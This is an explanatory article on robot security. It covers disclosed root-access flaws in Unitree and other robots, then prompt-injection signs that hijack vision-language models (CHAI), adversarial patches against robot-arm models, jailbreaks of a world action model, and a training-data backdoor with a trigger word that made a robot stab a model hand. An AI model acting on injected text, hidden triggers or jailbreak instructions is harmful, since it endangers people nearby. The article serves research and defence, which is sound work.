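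An intruder can do the same, because DDS by default doesn't require a new program to prove its identity. An optional extension gives each program a certificate, restricts the topics it may use and encrypts the messages, but somebody has to issue and renew the certificates. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1's DDS messages were unencrypted. The CAN bus in cars has a similar weakness, but its messages travel over wires inside the car, while DDS messages can travel over Wi-Fi. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020) records an earlier case, in which MiR's robots exposed their ROS messages on every network interface, including poorly secured Wi-Fi.

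At the lowest level, messages set the motors. A common rule for the torque *τ* at a joint is

*τ* = *k*(*q*\* − *q*) + *d*(*v*\* − *v*) + *τ*₀,

where *q* and *v* are the joint's angle and speed, and *q*\* and *v*\* are the targets in the latest message. The message also sets *k* and *d*, which determine how strongly the motor corrects a difference, and an extra torque *τ*₀. Suppose *k* is 100 newton-metres per radian. A message that moves the target by half a radian, about 29 degrees, immediately adds 50 newton-metres, roughly the twist from a 5 kg weight at the end of a one-metre bar. If *k*, *d* and *τ*₀ are all zero, the leg goes limp. The motor responds in the same way whether the message came from the walking software or from a stranger's laptop. An attacker can also use simpler commands, such as "walk forward", and leave the balancing to the robot's own software.

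The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), according to security researcher Olivier Laflamme, quoted in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). If its centre of mass is 70 centimetres above the floor, a fall releases about 280 joules, as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from nearly 3 metres. Cutting the power to a hijacked robot is therefore unsafe if someone is standing next to it, because the robot would fall.

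Outsiders can reach the internal messages in three ways. The first is Bluetooth, which a phone uses to send a new robot the owner's Wi-Fi password. The second is the phone app, which shows live video and sends driving commands that a program on the robot passes into DDS. The third is the robot's connection to Unitree's servers, which link it to an owner's account and deliver updates. A flaw in any of these may give an attacker root access (full control of a computer's operating system), which would let them publish any DDS message.

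The table lists the flaws that researchers disclosed in Unitree's robots. EDU models are versions for customers who want to write their own programs.

| Robot and disclosure | What the attacker needed | What the attacker gained | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1, spring 2025 | An access key for a remote service, from anywhere | Live video and a way into the owner's network | Unitree revoked the key |
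| Go2, B2, G1, H1 and R1, September 2025 | To be in Bluetooth range | Root access | Unitree announced updates |
| Go2, February 2026, messaging flaw | A connection to the robot's network | Root access | Blocked on ordinary models, probably not on EDU |
| Go2, February 2026, app flaw | Access to the phone app's stored data | Root access | Update in February 2026 |
| G1 EDU, August 2026, network flaw | A connection to the robot's network | Root access | Update in September 2026, not independently checked |
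| G1 EDU, August 2026, Bluetooth flaw | To be in Bluetooth range, with any Unitree account | Root access | Server fix in July 2026, then the same unchecked update |

### An undocumented tunnel in the Go1

Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre discovered that Unitree's Go1 robot dog opened a connection, or tunnel, to a remote-access service called CloudSail. Home routers block most connections from outside but let through replies to connections started by devices inside, so someone elsewhere could use the tunnel to reach the robot. The advisory *CVE-2025-2894*, titled with the vulnerability's public identifier, adds that the tunnel exposed the network the robot was connected to, and that Unitree neither documented the tunnel nor asked owners whether they wanted it.

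Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) describes the dogs' locations and live video as open to anyone who came across the service's web interface. According to the advisory, however, an outsider needed a valid access key. With one, Makris and Finisterre could reach any dog that was online and watch through its camera without logging in. An attacker could take full control by using the factory password of the dog's onboard computer, if the owner had never changed it. SecurityWeek reports that 1,919 devices had connected to the service at some point, but only two were still active.

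Unitree revoked the key two days after receiving the report. This protected every dog at once, including those whose owners had never heard of the problem. But the tunnel program remained on the dogs, so the CVE entry also advises owners to disable it.

Unitree, or anyone else with the key, could use the tunnel to enter a customer's network without the customer's knowledge. Axios calls the tunnel a backdoor, which suggests that Unitree meant to have secret access, but the evidence also fits carelessness. The researchers found leftovers of an older tunnel program that no longer ran, and a company planning to spy on its customers would have good reason to keep strangers from using the same tunnel.

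### One Bluetooth key for every robot

On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree models. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* called it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

The robots encrypted their set-up messages, but they all used the same key, which Makris had published in July. Anyone with the key could pass as the owner. The robot then handled the Wi-Fi name and password carelessly, so its operating system would run, with root access, any commands hidden in them. A key shared by a whole fleet stays secret only until someone takes one robot apart and reads it, which buyers can do.

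Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only restarted the robot. Makris said a real attacker could install spying software that runs whenever the robot starts, and could block later updates without the owner noticing. He was particularly worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2. He said they had ignored his attempts to warn them.

The researchers first contacted Unitree in May. They say the company stopped replying in July, so they went public. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree wrote on LinkedIn that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would deliver them soon, but it did not say which flaws remained. In May 2026, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) covered an investigation by Benn Jordan and included a picture of him running commands on a robot dog through the Wi-Fi password. At least one dog in use apparently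 still had a flaw of this kind eight months after the disclosure, although it may have been running old software.

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot-security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to put their robots on a separate Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. He said an owner would have to hack the robot to secure it properly. Most owners can't do that, so they have to rely on Unitree for security.

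### What the G1 sends to China

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre also audited the G1 in September 2025. They recorded its traffic for ten minutes and found that the robot sent a status message of about 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a longer report by Mayoral-Vilches, places the receiving servers in China. The messages contained battery readings, the tilt of the body, the torque and temperature of every joint, and a list of running services. The robot did not notify its operator that it was sending them.

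The shorter paper's abstract goes further and describes the robot as a trojan horse that continuously sends out data from several kinds of sensor. But the messages the paper describes in detail contain data about the robot, not about the people around it. The G1 has two microphones, cameras and a LiDAR, and their data circulate inside the robot over DDS, where anyone on the local network can read them. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't confirm from their limited inspection that the robot was sending sound or video to the servers.

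The paper's numbers leave the question open. One 4.6-kilobyte message every 300 seconds averages about 120 bits per second, or 1.3 megabytes a day. But the paper reports 1.03 megabits per second on the main connection during the recording. If steady, that rate would add up to about 11 gigabytes a day, more than 8,000 times as much and enough for compressed video. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The higher figure may be a short burst or a measuring error. An owner could check by measuring how much data leaves a G1 over a whole day.

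Even a clear answer would hold only for the software version tested. The longer report describes a second service on the robot that handles updates and receives commands, so Unitree could change what the robot sends. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that Chinese law could give the state access to the data, and that collecting it without consent may break European privacy law.

The team also ran an AI agent, made by Alias Robotics, on the G1's own computer. The agent mapped the robot's connections to Unitree's servers and prepared ways to attack them. A server rejected its anonymous logins, and the team stopped before trying the robot's own credentials. The test supports the idea that a robot can be a foothold in somebody else's network, but it doesn't show that the agent could have broken into the servers.

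Some of the paper's overall judgements deserve caution. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot, and their comparison table lists it as having no hardcoded secrets, although they report elsewhere that the entire fleet shares keys. They also conclude that humanoids need AI-powered defences, which Alias Robotics develops.

### Programs the Go2 accepted from strangers

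Laflamme and a fellow researcher bought a Go2 with their own money. It arrived on 24 October 2025, and within two days they had found a way to take it over. Laflamme (2026) says in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* that they had a head start because hobbyists had already unlocked that version of the robot's software.

Go2 owners can build a routine in the phone app by joining coloured blocks, such as "walk" and "turn", which the robot runs as a program. On the software version the researchers first tried, the robot accepted these programs from any device on its network, without authentication, and ran them with root access. On ordinary models, a newer version no longer exposed the relevant DDS topics. But Unitree had not fixed the code that ran the programs, so the researchers altered the blocks stored in the phone app and got root access again. They could also attach their own code to a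 button combination on the robot's controller, so that the code stayed on the robot and ran whenever someone pressed those buttons.

Unitree responded much better than it had a few months earlier. Its security team replied the day after the first message, reproduced both attacks, and opened an official channel for reporting flaws on 19 November. In one serious lapse, somebody passed the confidential report outside the company, and a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted it on X, apparently without realizing it was private. Unitree released its update for the app flaw on 24 February 2026, 117 days after the discovery. The company also began reviewing the programs that users share through its marketplace, since a shared program could carry the same attack to many robots.

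According to Laflamme, the messaging flaw will probably remain on EDU models because buyers such as universities need their own computers to send commands to the robot. Certificates could distinguish a university's laptops from a visitor's, but Unitree would have to make them easy enough for students to set up. Until then, the Wi-Fi password is the main protection, and everyone in the laboratory may have it.

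### UniBLEed and robots that infect each other

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 and published his results on 27 August 2026 under the name UniBLEed. He found two separate ways to gain root access to the EDU model.

The first works over the network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes a program that passes outside messages into DDS without authentication. The robot's chatbot also let users upload reference documents without checking where it saved them. An attacker could save a file in a folder whose contents the robot trusted, then send a DDS message to run it. The upload flaw is an ordinary file-handling error, and exploiting it doesn't involve manipulating the chatbot's language model.

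Unitree had improved the design of its Bluetooth set-up since UniPwn, so that it now depended on a key specific to each robot. A G1 would give this key to any nearby phone, but encrypted so that only Unitree's servers could read it. The phone app sent the encrypted key to the servers, which returned it decrypted. However, the servers did this for any logged-in user without checking whether that user owned the robot, and anyone could create a free account. With the key, an attacker could use the Wi-Fi set-up program, which had a buffer overflow, a flaw that let it write more data than it had reserved space for and overwrite neighbouring memory. Laflamme used this flaw to run his own commands.

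A compromised G1 could repeat the attack on another one nearby. Makris and Finisterre had warned in 2025 that UniPwn might spread from robot to robot. Laflamme tested such spread, but only between two G1s in one room. In a larger group, if a compromised robot comes within range of *m* vulnerable ones before someone repairs it, and each attack succeeds with probability *p*, it infects *mp* others on average. The number of infected robots grows at first if *mp* is more than 1. In a warehouse with 50 vulnerable G1s in range of one another, *m* is 49, so a success rate of just over 2% would be enough. A G1 that is the only one in its building infects none. Laflamme's test showed that *p* is above zero, but not how large it is among many robots with different software versions and a lot of radio traffic.

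Unlike UniPwn, UniBLEed also depended on Unitree's servers, because a compromised robot had to get a neighbour's key from them before infecting it. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, which broke Laflamme's original attack chain for every G1 at once. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot, or a key collected earlier. UniPwn's shared key was already public, so Unitree could stop that attack only by updating each robot.

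The remaining faults were in the G1's own software. On 28 August The Hacker News could not verify any version that fixed them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Laflamme says Unitree released an update on 1 September that reportedly blocks the chain, but he hasn't checked it. He praised the company's security team, as he had after the Go2 reports. Paganini puts Laflamme's reward at $5,000, and Modern Robotics & A.I. puts it at $6,700.

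Unitree's handling of reports clearly improved between 2025 and 2026, and its robots may also have become harder to break into. Laflamme spent two days on the Go2 and about three months on the G1. This is weak evidence, because the robots are different and he may have kept working on the G1 after finding the first flaw.

### Similar mistakes at other companies

The Vision 60, a four-legged robot from the American company Ghost Robotics, is a useful comparison because armed forces and security teams use it. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes an INCIBE advisory on three serious flaws that Spanish researchers found in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, then watch through its cameras, steer it or trigger its emergency stop. A modified app could join the real operator's session unnoticed,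 and an attacker on the same network could cut the operator off and keep control. INCIBE knew of no fix. A buyer who avoids Unitree because of restrictions on Chinese suppliers could still get a robot that lacks a basic login check.

Factory robots have the same kind of problem. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* describes a flaw in software from Universal Robots, whose robot arms work beside people. An attacker who could reach one network service on the robot could run commands on it without logging in. The company released a fix, but each customer has to install it. The attack works only if the service is switched on, and a company firewall would normally block attackers on the internet, though not a compromised computer on the same factory network.

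Two makers of robot vacuums made a different mistake on their servers. A server should check both who is sending a message and what that sender is allowed to do. DJI, better known for drones, got the second check wrong for its Romo vacuums. A customer who wanted to steer his Romo with a games controller used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. In early 2026 he found that he could also reach about 6,700 other Romos.

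Each Shark vacuum had a digital certificate that proved its identity, but the certificate's permissions were too broad. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., a researcher known as tokay0 took the certificate from a vacuum he had bought and used it to control a second one. On models with the right hardware, he could see live video, a stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. He watched one region of the cloud service for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of those machines sent a reply linked to the command feature. He didn't try to control them, so 674,000 is at best a rough estimate of how many he could have reached. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the permissions on its servers in July 2026, and owners didn't have to do anything.

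A robot vacuum is unlikely to hurt many people by driving into them, so its camera matters more to its owners than its motors do, whereas both matter in a humanoid. The flaws also differ in reach, since Laflamme had to be within Bluetooth range of a G1, while one badly written permission may have exposed hundreds of thousands of vacuums to anyone with a Shark certificate.

### What a count of robot flaws can show

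An open database of known flaws in robots, drones and related AI software went online on 2 December 2026. The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, runs it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which covers data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 records assessed, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby. Another 8 require the attacker to touch the hardware, and the other 229 probably require some existing access to the machine's software.

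Those figures include AI software that runs on ordinary computers. Of the 255 records specific to robots, 167 describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network with no login and no action by the user. That fits the cases above, where the weak points were mostly set-up programs, message channels and accounts. The attacker may need access to a local network, however, which in Universal Robots' case would usually be the one inside the factory.

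The group found confirmed fixes for 127 of the 255 robot records, or 49.8%, compared with 90% for AI software. The true share for robots may be higher, because some fixes are hard to find. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, about an earlier project, points out that CVE entries don't contain information about fixes, so someone has to look for it elsewhere. AI software is often open-source, and its fixes are public, but a robot maker may send out an update without saying what it repairs. If half of the 128 unconfirmed flaws had been fixed this way, the true share would be about 75%. UniBLEed is hard to classify because an update exists but the researcher who found the flaws hasn't tested it.

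Counts also depend heavily on which robots researchers can afford. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that they focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and cheap. A Go1 cost less than $4,000 in the United States, and a G1 costs about $20,000. Suppose two makers' robots each have *N* flaws, and a week of work finds a fraction *r* of those that remain. After *t* weeks, researchers have found

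*n* = *N*(1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ).

If *N* is 40 and *r* is 2%, researchers find about 25 flaws in 50 weeks of work on the cheap robot and about 4 in 5 weeks on the expensive one. The cheap robot then looks six times as bad, although both are equally insecure. A company that welcomes reports and pays for them, as Unitree now does, may also accumulate more records than one that ignores researchers or threatens to sue them.

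How people divide flaws into records matters too. INCIBE's advisory lists three numbered records for one version of the Vision 60 app, while VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* puts several linked flaws under one number. VulnCheck rates their severity at 7.7 out of 10, assuming no effect beyond the vulnerable system, so the score leaves out what the robot might hit. The Robotic Hacking Community tried to judge physical danger separately and decided that 81 of the robot records could seriously affect safety. It stresses that this is its own assessment, not a count of attacks.

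The security firm VicOne helped build the database and has a commercial interest in the subject. The database went public on the day VicOne began exhibiting at a robot fair in Osaka, where it planned to show attacks on real robots and its products for preventing them, according to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026*. VicOne's interest doesn't invalidate the figures, but it is a good reason to check the records, which are open to anyone, before repeating the headline percentage.

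The number of recorded flaws will probably rise quickly as AI makes them easier to find. The Romo's owner came across its flaw while trying to play with his vacuum. Modern Robotics & A.I. also reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known bugs in code without hints. A jump in records in 2027 could therefore mean that more people are looking, even if robots are getting safer. Criminals can use the same tools on robots that nobody has updated.

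### European rules for robot makers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will legally require many of the missing checks. It covers most products that contain software and connect to a network, including robots, as well as the maker's own cloud services if the product needs them to work. It should therefore cover errors like Shark's and the missing ownership check at Unitree. Cars have their own rules, and the Act exempts products developed solely for defence.

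The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws. They must ship products with secure settings, protect them against unauthorized access and collect no more data than the products need. They must also list the software components they use, give researchers a way to report flaws, and provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Fines for the worst violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Selling new robots with UniPwn's published key would be hard to defend under these rules.

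One of the Act's duties has applied since 11 September 2026. Makers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a flaw in their product, and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. This includes products they sold before the Act took effect. The duty doesn't cover a flaw that a researcher has only demonstrated, so none of the Unitree disclosures would necessarily have triggered it. But the reports should gradually provide evidence of real attacks, which the flaw databases lack.

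HeadTopics reports that another EU law, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and requires that malicious interference with a machine's controls not lead to a dangerous situation. The maker of a robot arm can meet much of this requirement with a separate safety controller that limits speed and force regardless of what the main computer commands. This is harder for a humanoid, because its legs need large, fast torques to recover from a stumble. A limit low enough to make a hijacked robot harmless could also make one working normally fall over.

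## Robots that take instructions in language: signs, patches and spoken commands

An intruder with root access to a robot can send commands straight to its motors. An attacker may not need that access if the robot takes instructions in language, because its software acts on the words it reads and anyone can put words in front of its camera. Researchers have used printed signs to make a small robot car choose to drive at an obstacle, and printed patterns to make robot arms fail at simple tasks. These experiments used research software, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to products.

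### Two ways to give a robot a language model

In one design, a vision-language model makes a decision and conventional software carries it out. The operator writes a system prompt, a fixed text that describes the model's task, such as choosing a safe roof for a drone to land on. The model receives this prompt with a picture from the drone's camera and names a roof in words, and an ordinary flight controller flies the drone there. Developers like this design because a model trained on a wide range of text and pictures may handle situations that driving recordings rarely contain, such as an overturned lorry or a flooded street.

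A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction, such as "put the bottle in the pot", and outputs robot movements without first writing out a decision. OpenVLA, an open model that many researchers use, produces seven numbers at each step. Three move the robot's hand, three turn it, and one opens or closes the gripper. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, produces eight steps at a time and runs 20 steps a second, so it takes in a new picture every 0.4 seconds. A related type, the world action model, also predicts how the scene will change. An engineer can check a written decision against other sensors before the machine moves, but checking a stream of numbers this way is harder.

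Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the first design as

*y* = *f*ₗ( *f*ᵥ(*I*), *f*ₜ(*p*) ).

Here *f*ᵥ turns the image *I* into lists of numbers, and *f*ₜ does the same with the system prompt *p*. The language model *f*ₗ takes both and writes the answer *y*. It receives the words on a sign and the words from the operator as the same kind of data, and the formula gives neither priority. Training can teach a model to favour the operator's words, but it can't guarantee that the model always will.

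The model also can't ignore all the words in a scene, because many of them are genuine instructions. A car has to obey a stop sign or a sign held up by a road worker but disregard a stranger's poster, even though its model receives all three through the same camera. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. The text might be hidden in a web page to attack a chatbot, or it can be on a wall to attack a robot.

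### Choosing the words and the colours together

The attacker in *CHAI* (command hijacking against embodied AI) can put a sign in the robot's view but can't touch the robot or break into its software. The attacker knows the system prompt and can send the model pictures and see its answers, but can't see how the model works inside.

The attacker doesn't know exactly which picture the robot will take. Burbano and colleagues therefore start with *n* pictures of the kind of scene they expect and look for the sign *π* that works on as many of them as possible:

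maximize Σᵢ 1[ *f*(*p*, *g*(*I*ᵢ, *π*)) = *y*ᵢ ].

The function *g* pastes the sign into picture *I*ᵢ, *f* is the model's answer, and *y*ᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. Each picture that produces the wanted answer adds one to the total. Expectation over transformation, the method for making stickers that work from many angles, uses the same idea, but here *π* includes the sign's wording as well as its appearance.

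A second language model proposes short phrases and receives a report on how each one did, until there is a list of ten. An optimizer then tries combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, and focuses on the kinds that do well. Ten phrases and the usual 16.8 million values for each colour give nearly 3 quadrillion combinations, so the optimizer can test only a tiny sample.

A sign's colours can affect whether a model follows it, even when the model can read the words either way. In one street scene with pedestrians on a crossing, a one-word sign telling the car to go ahead had no effect, but the same word in slightly different colours made the driving system go. One pair of pictures is weak evidence, since these models can give different answers to the same question. The landing test provides better evidence. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced,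 well-chosen phrases in plain colours worked 25.5% of the time, and optimizing the colours raised this to 72.75%. A badly chosen phrase in optimized colours worked only 6.3% of the time, so optimizing the colours doesn't make up for poor wording. According to UC Santa Cruz's own account, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, it isn't entirely clear why a sign's appearance has this effect.

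### Four test systems

Burbano and colleagues tested four systems, each with GPT-4o and with InternVL, a smaller open model. The first was a drone that had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one in an emergency. The second, DriveLM, is a research system that asks a model a series of questions about six street photographs and then chooses a driving action. The third, CloudTrack, helps a drone find a car that matches a written description. The fourth, a small robot car with a front camera, had to decide whether to stop for another vehicle in its way.

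The published rates go up to 95.5% for tracking, 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for landing, and are at least 87% for the robot car. The 95.5% figure appears in the paper's introduction, but the highest tracking rate in its tables is 92.5%. UC Santa Cruz gives 68.1% for landing, not 72.8%. Neither discrepancy is explained. The table below shows the results on pictures that the team had not used to design the signs.

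| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving (DriveLM) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking (CloudTrack) | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the road | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

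InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the driving cases even when there was no sign, so it drove poorly even without an attack. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without signs but followed them much more often when they were present. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better reading ability. If they are right, more capable models could be easier to attack in this way, although two models are too few to establish a pattern.

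The robot car's rates come from photographs taken with its camera in different positions and lighting. They measure how often the model gave the wrong command, not how often the car crashed. The best evidence of an effect on the whole system comes from a flight simulator, where the drone flew and landed by itself. Without a sign, the drone chose the clear roof every time. When the team put a sign on the other roof, which had debris scattered over it, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

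In the robot car test, GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the vehicle ahead and the danger of a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe. The model had perceived the obstacle correctly, so extra sensors would have helped little if they had only given it a better description of that obstacle.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacks depend heavily on the assumption that the attacker knows the system prompt. Burbano and colleagues defend it by saying that system prompts often appear in product documentation or leak. That is plausible for a product that thousands of people own, but less so for a police drone. In the tracking test, the police ask the drone to find a particular force's patrol car. The attacker puts that force's name on a civilian car, and wouldn't know what to write without knowing what the drone was looking for.

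This test also uses a loose definition of an instruction. A false name on a car is a false claim about the car, and it might fool a person watching from the air. The landing sign is likewise a false claim about the roof. The driving signs are the clearest commands, and a human driver who saw pedestrians on the crossing would ignore them.

The attacker needs only a rough knowledge of the place. Signs computed for a single picture worked in 84% of cases on that picture but in 48% on new ones. Signs computed for several pictures kept nearly all their effect on new pictures. They also still worked in simulated rain. In a few examples the model obeyed signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which could help hide an attack from passers-by who don't read those languages.

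The 81.8% for driving comes from tests in which DriveLM answered questions about photographs from a public dataset, so it isn't a rate for any car on the road. No separate braking system, LiDAR or stored map could override its answers. A robotaxi that used a vision-language model only for advice on unusual scenes might behave quite differently.

Signs worked better than adversarial patches against this kind of model, though the comparison is rough. Burbano and colleagues computed a patch for the landing task with full access to another open model, LLaVA. The patch succeeded in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the image and in 40% when it covered 64%, but a patch that large would be hard to place on a real roof.

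### Patterns that stop a robot arm from working

Adversarial patches are much more effective against vision-language-action models. Almost any persistent error will make an arm miss the object, so the attacker doesn't have to cause one particular wrong decision. Most researchers therefore count an attack as successful if the robot fails its task. This measure doesn't distinguish between an arm that freezes, one that drops a bottle and one that hits somebody, and it includes failures that would have happened without the attack.

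The clearest test on a real robot comes from Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They ran OpenVLA on an industrial arm under an overhead camera and mounted an 18 cm printed pattern in the workspace, facing the camera. The arm put a bottle into a pot in 72% of 50 trials without the pattern and 12% with it. It moved a toy tiger between two bowls in 58% of trials without the pattern and 8% with it. The attacker sees only the beginning of a task and cannot change the pattern after that. But computing the pattern requires information from inside the model, such as which parts of the image it weights most when processing each word of the instruction, and this is hard to get unless the model is open.

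The real-robot test has no trials with a harmless picture in the same place. Harmless objects easily disrupt these models, so the pattern may not account for the whole drop in success. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes that comparison in simulation, where OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks with nothing added to the scene and 39.5% with an ordinary picture in it. If a harmless picture had the same proportional effect on the real arm, success on the bottle task would fall from 72% to about 57%, and the pattern would still account for most of the drop to 12%.

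Han and colleagues steered an image generator to produce patches that look like normal objects but disrupt the robot. In their most realistic setting, where the attacker sees only the movements the model outputs, the patches made OpenVLA fail 86% of simulated tasks and π0-FAST fail every task. With an ordinary picture instead, π0-FAST failed 20.8%. By default, the method sends the model about 205,000 queries for each patch, which would take more than two days at one query a second. A company that ran the model on its own servers could notice the queries, but somebody who owned a robot with the model on board could send them unobserved.

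### One patch for five models

An attacker who can't query the victim's model has to compute a patch on a different model and hope it transfers. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026), Liu, Lin and colleagues tested this in simulation. They computed a 25 cm square pattern with full access to one model, FastWAM, and laid it under an object the robot had to handle. They then used the same pattern, unchanged, against four other models. Each figure in the table is the share of 400 attempts in which the robot completed its task.

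| Model | No patch | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (full access) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 41.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 41.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 24.25% |

The random pattern was in the same place as the computed one, so the difference between the last two columns is a fair measure of what the computation adds. The difference is large for every model, whereas the traffic-sign patterns mostly failed to transfer to production cars. One likely reason is that all five models perform the same benchmark tasks in the same simulator, with similar views of the same objects, while five robots from different makers would have less in common.

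The pattern's position mattered as much as its content. When Liu and colleagues put the computed pattern at fixed spots on the table instead of under the object, the robots completed between 50% and 91% of their tasks. An attacker can also use the position to partly control which step fails. When the team put the pattern under the second object in two-object tasks, the robots succeeded in only 10 of 300 attempts, and in 87% of the failures they had already handled the first object correctly. A saboteur could in principle slide a patterned mat under one product to make a packing robot fail at that product and handle the rest normally.

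The team also printed the patterns and tried them on a real robot. The patterns disrupted it, but the paper's main text doesn't give any success rates for this test, so the main evidence comes from the simulation.

### Errors that outlast the patch

Removing a patch restores the robot's view but doesn't move its arm back to where it should be. Suppose a patch shifts every movement command by 5 millimetres in the same direction. At 20 commands a second, the hand is 10 centimetres off course after one second. Errors of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel and typically leave it about 2 centimetres off.

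In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well a robot recovers from a patch attack. They let a digital patch disrupt OpenVLA-OFT in a simulator, then removed it and let the unaltered model continue. When they removed the patch five rounds of eight steps (about two seconds) after its first measurable effect, the robot still finished the task in 25 of 69 cases (36.2%), compared with 95.7% after a random patch in the same place.

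The computed patch leads the robot into situations that are worse than the size or direction of its errors can explain. Wu and colleagues tested this by pushing the robot off course with artificial errors of the same size as those the patch caused. The robot recovered in 89.9% of cases when the errors changed direction and in 87% when they always pointed the same way. The team did not find out why the patch's errors were worse. In all the failures, the robot ran out of time with every object still in the workspace, so it might have recovered more often if given longer.

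Han and colleagues tested a printed patch on a real arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, carried on when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. This differs from the simulator result because the real arm froze where it was and had nothing to recover from, while the patch in the simulator pushed the arm somewhere it had trouble getting back from.

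### Harmful instructions and hidden triggers

An attacker who can speak or type to a robot doesn't need a patch. Chatbot developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wording that gets round this training. Researchers have shown that some robots with language models can also be talked into harmful acts. An action model outputs only movements, so it can't refuse in words as a chatbot can, and the closest it can come to refusing is to stay still.

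That makes success hard to define. In *JailWAM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that harmful instructions succeeded 84.2% of the time against one world action model in a simulator. They count an instruction as successful if the arm collided with something or swung wildly, but also if it locked up or went round in a loop. A robot that locks up when someone asks it to hurt a person has arguably done the right thing, even if by accident. The 84.2% is therefore an upper limit on how often the instructions caused dangerous movement.

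The harm also depends on who can give the robot instructions. A factory arm that takes instructions only from a supervisor's computer can be misused by the supervisor or by anyone who breaks into that computer. If a household robot listens for spoken commands, any visitor can give it one, and it might also act on speech from a television.

A demonstration at the IROS 2026 robotics conference received more attention than any of these studies because a robot attacked a model of a human hand with a knife after hearing or reading a single word. According to Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, the researchers had planted this behaviour beforehand with a method called MuTRAP. They altered a small part of the robot's training data to create a hidden component that stayed inactive until the trigger word appeared, so the word would have no effect on a robot trained on clean data.

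Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a trigger. If the trigger is one word from a vocabulary of 10,000 and is no more common than the rest, a test with 100 instructions of eight words each has about an 8% chance of including it. An attacker would choose a rarer word. Koetsier reports success rates near 100% on several robot models but does not say how many trials were run. This is a supply-chain attack, because the attacker must tamper with the training data or supply the finished model. Buyers who download models from strangers have the most reason to worry.

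### Defences, measured and unmeasured

Simple image filters hardly help against the patch. Wang, Han and colleagues compressed or blurred each picture before OpenVLA received it, to try to destroy the patch's fine detail. The average failure rate in simulation fell from 81% to 79.2% with compression and 80.2% with blurring.

Training on attacked pictures helps more, if the retrained model takes over quickly. Wu and colleagues switched to the retrained model one round (0.4 seconds) or five rounds (2 seconds) after the patch began to have an effect, and left the patch in view. They tested the model with patches that were not in its training data, on two sets of simulated tasks called Long and Goal. The table shows how often the robot completed the task.

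| Training | Long, after 0.4 s | Long, after 2 s | Goal, after 0.4 s | Goal, after 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary image distortions | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Patches added to recordings of normal runs | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
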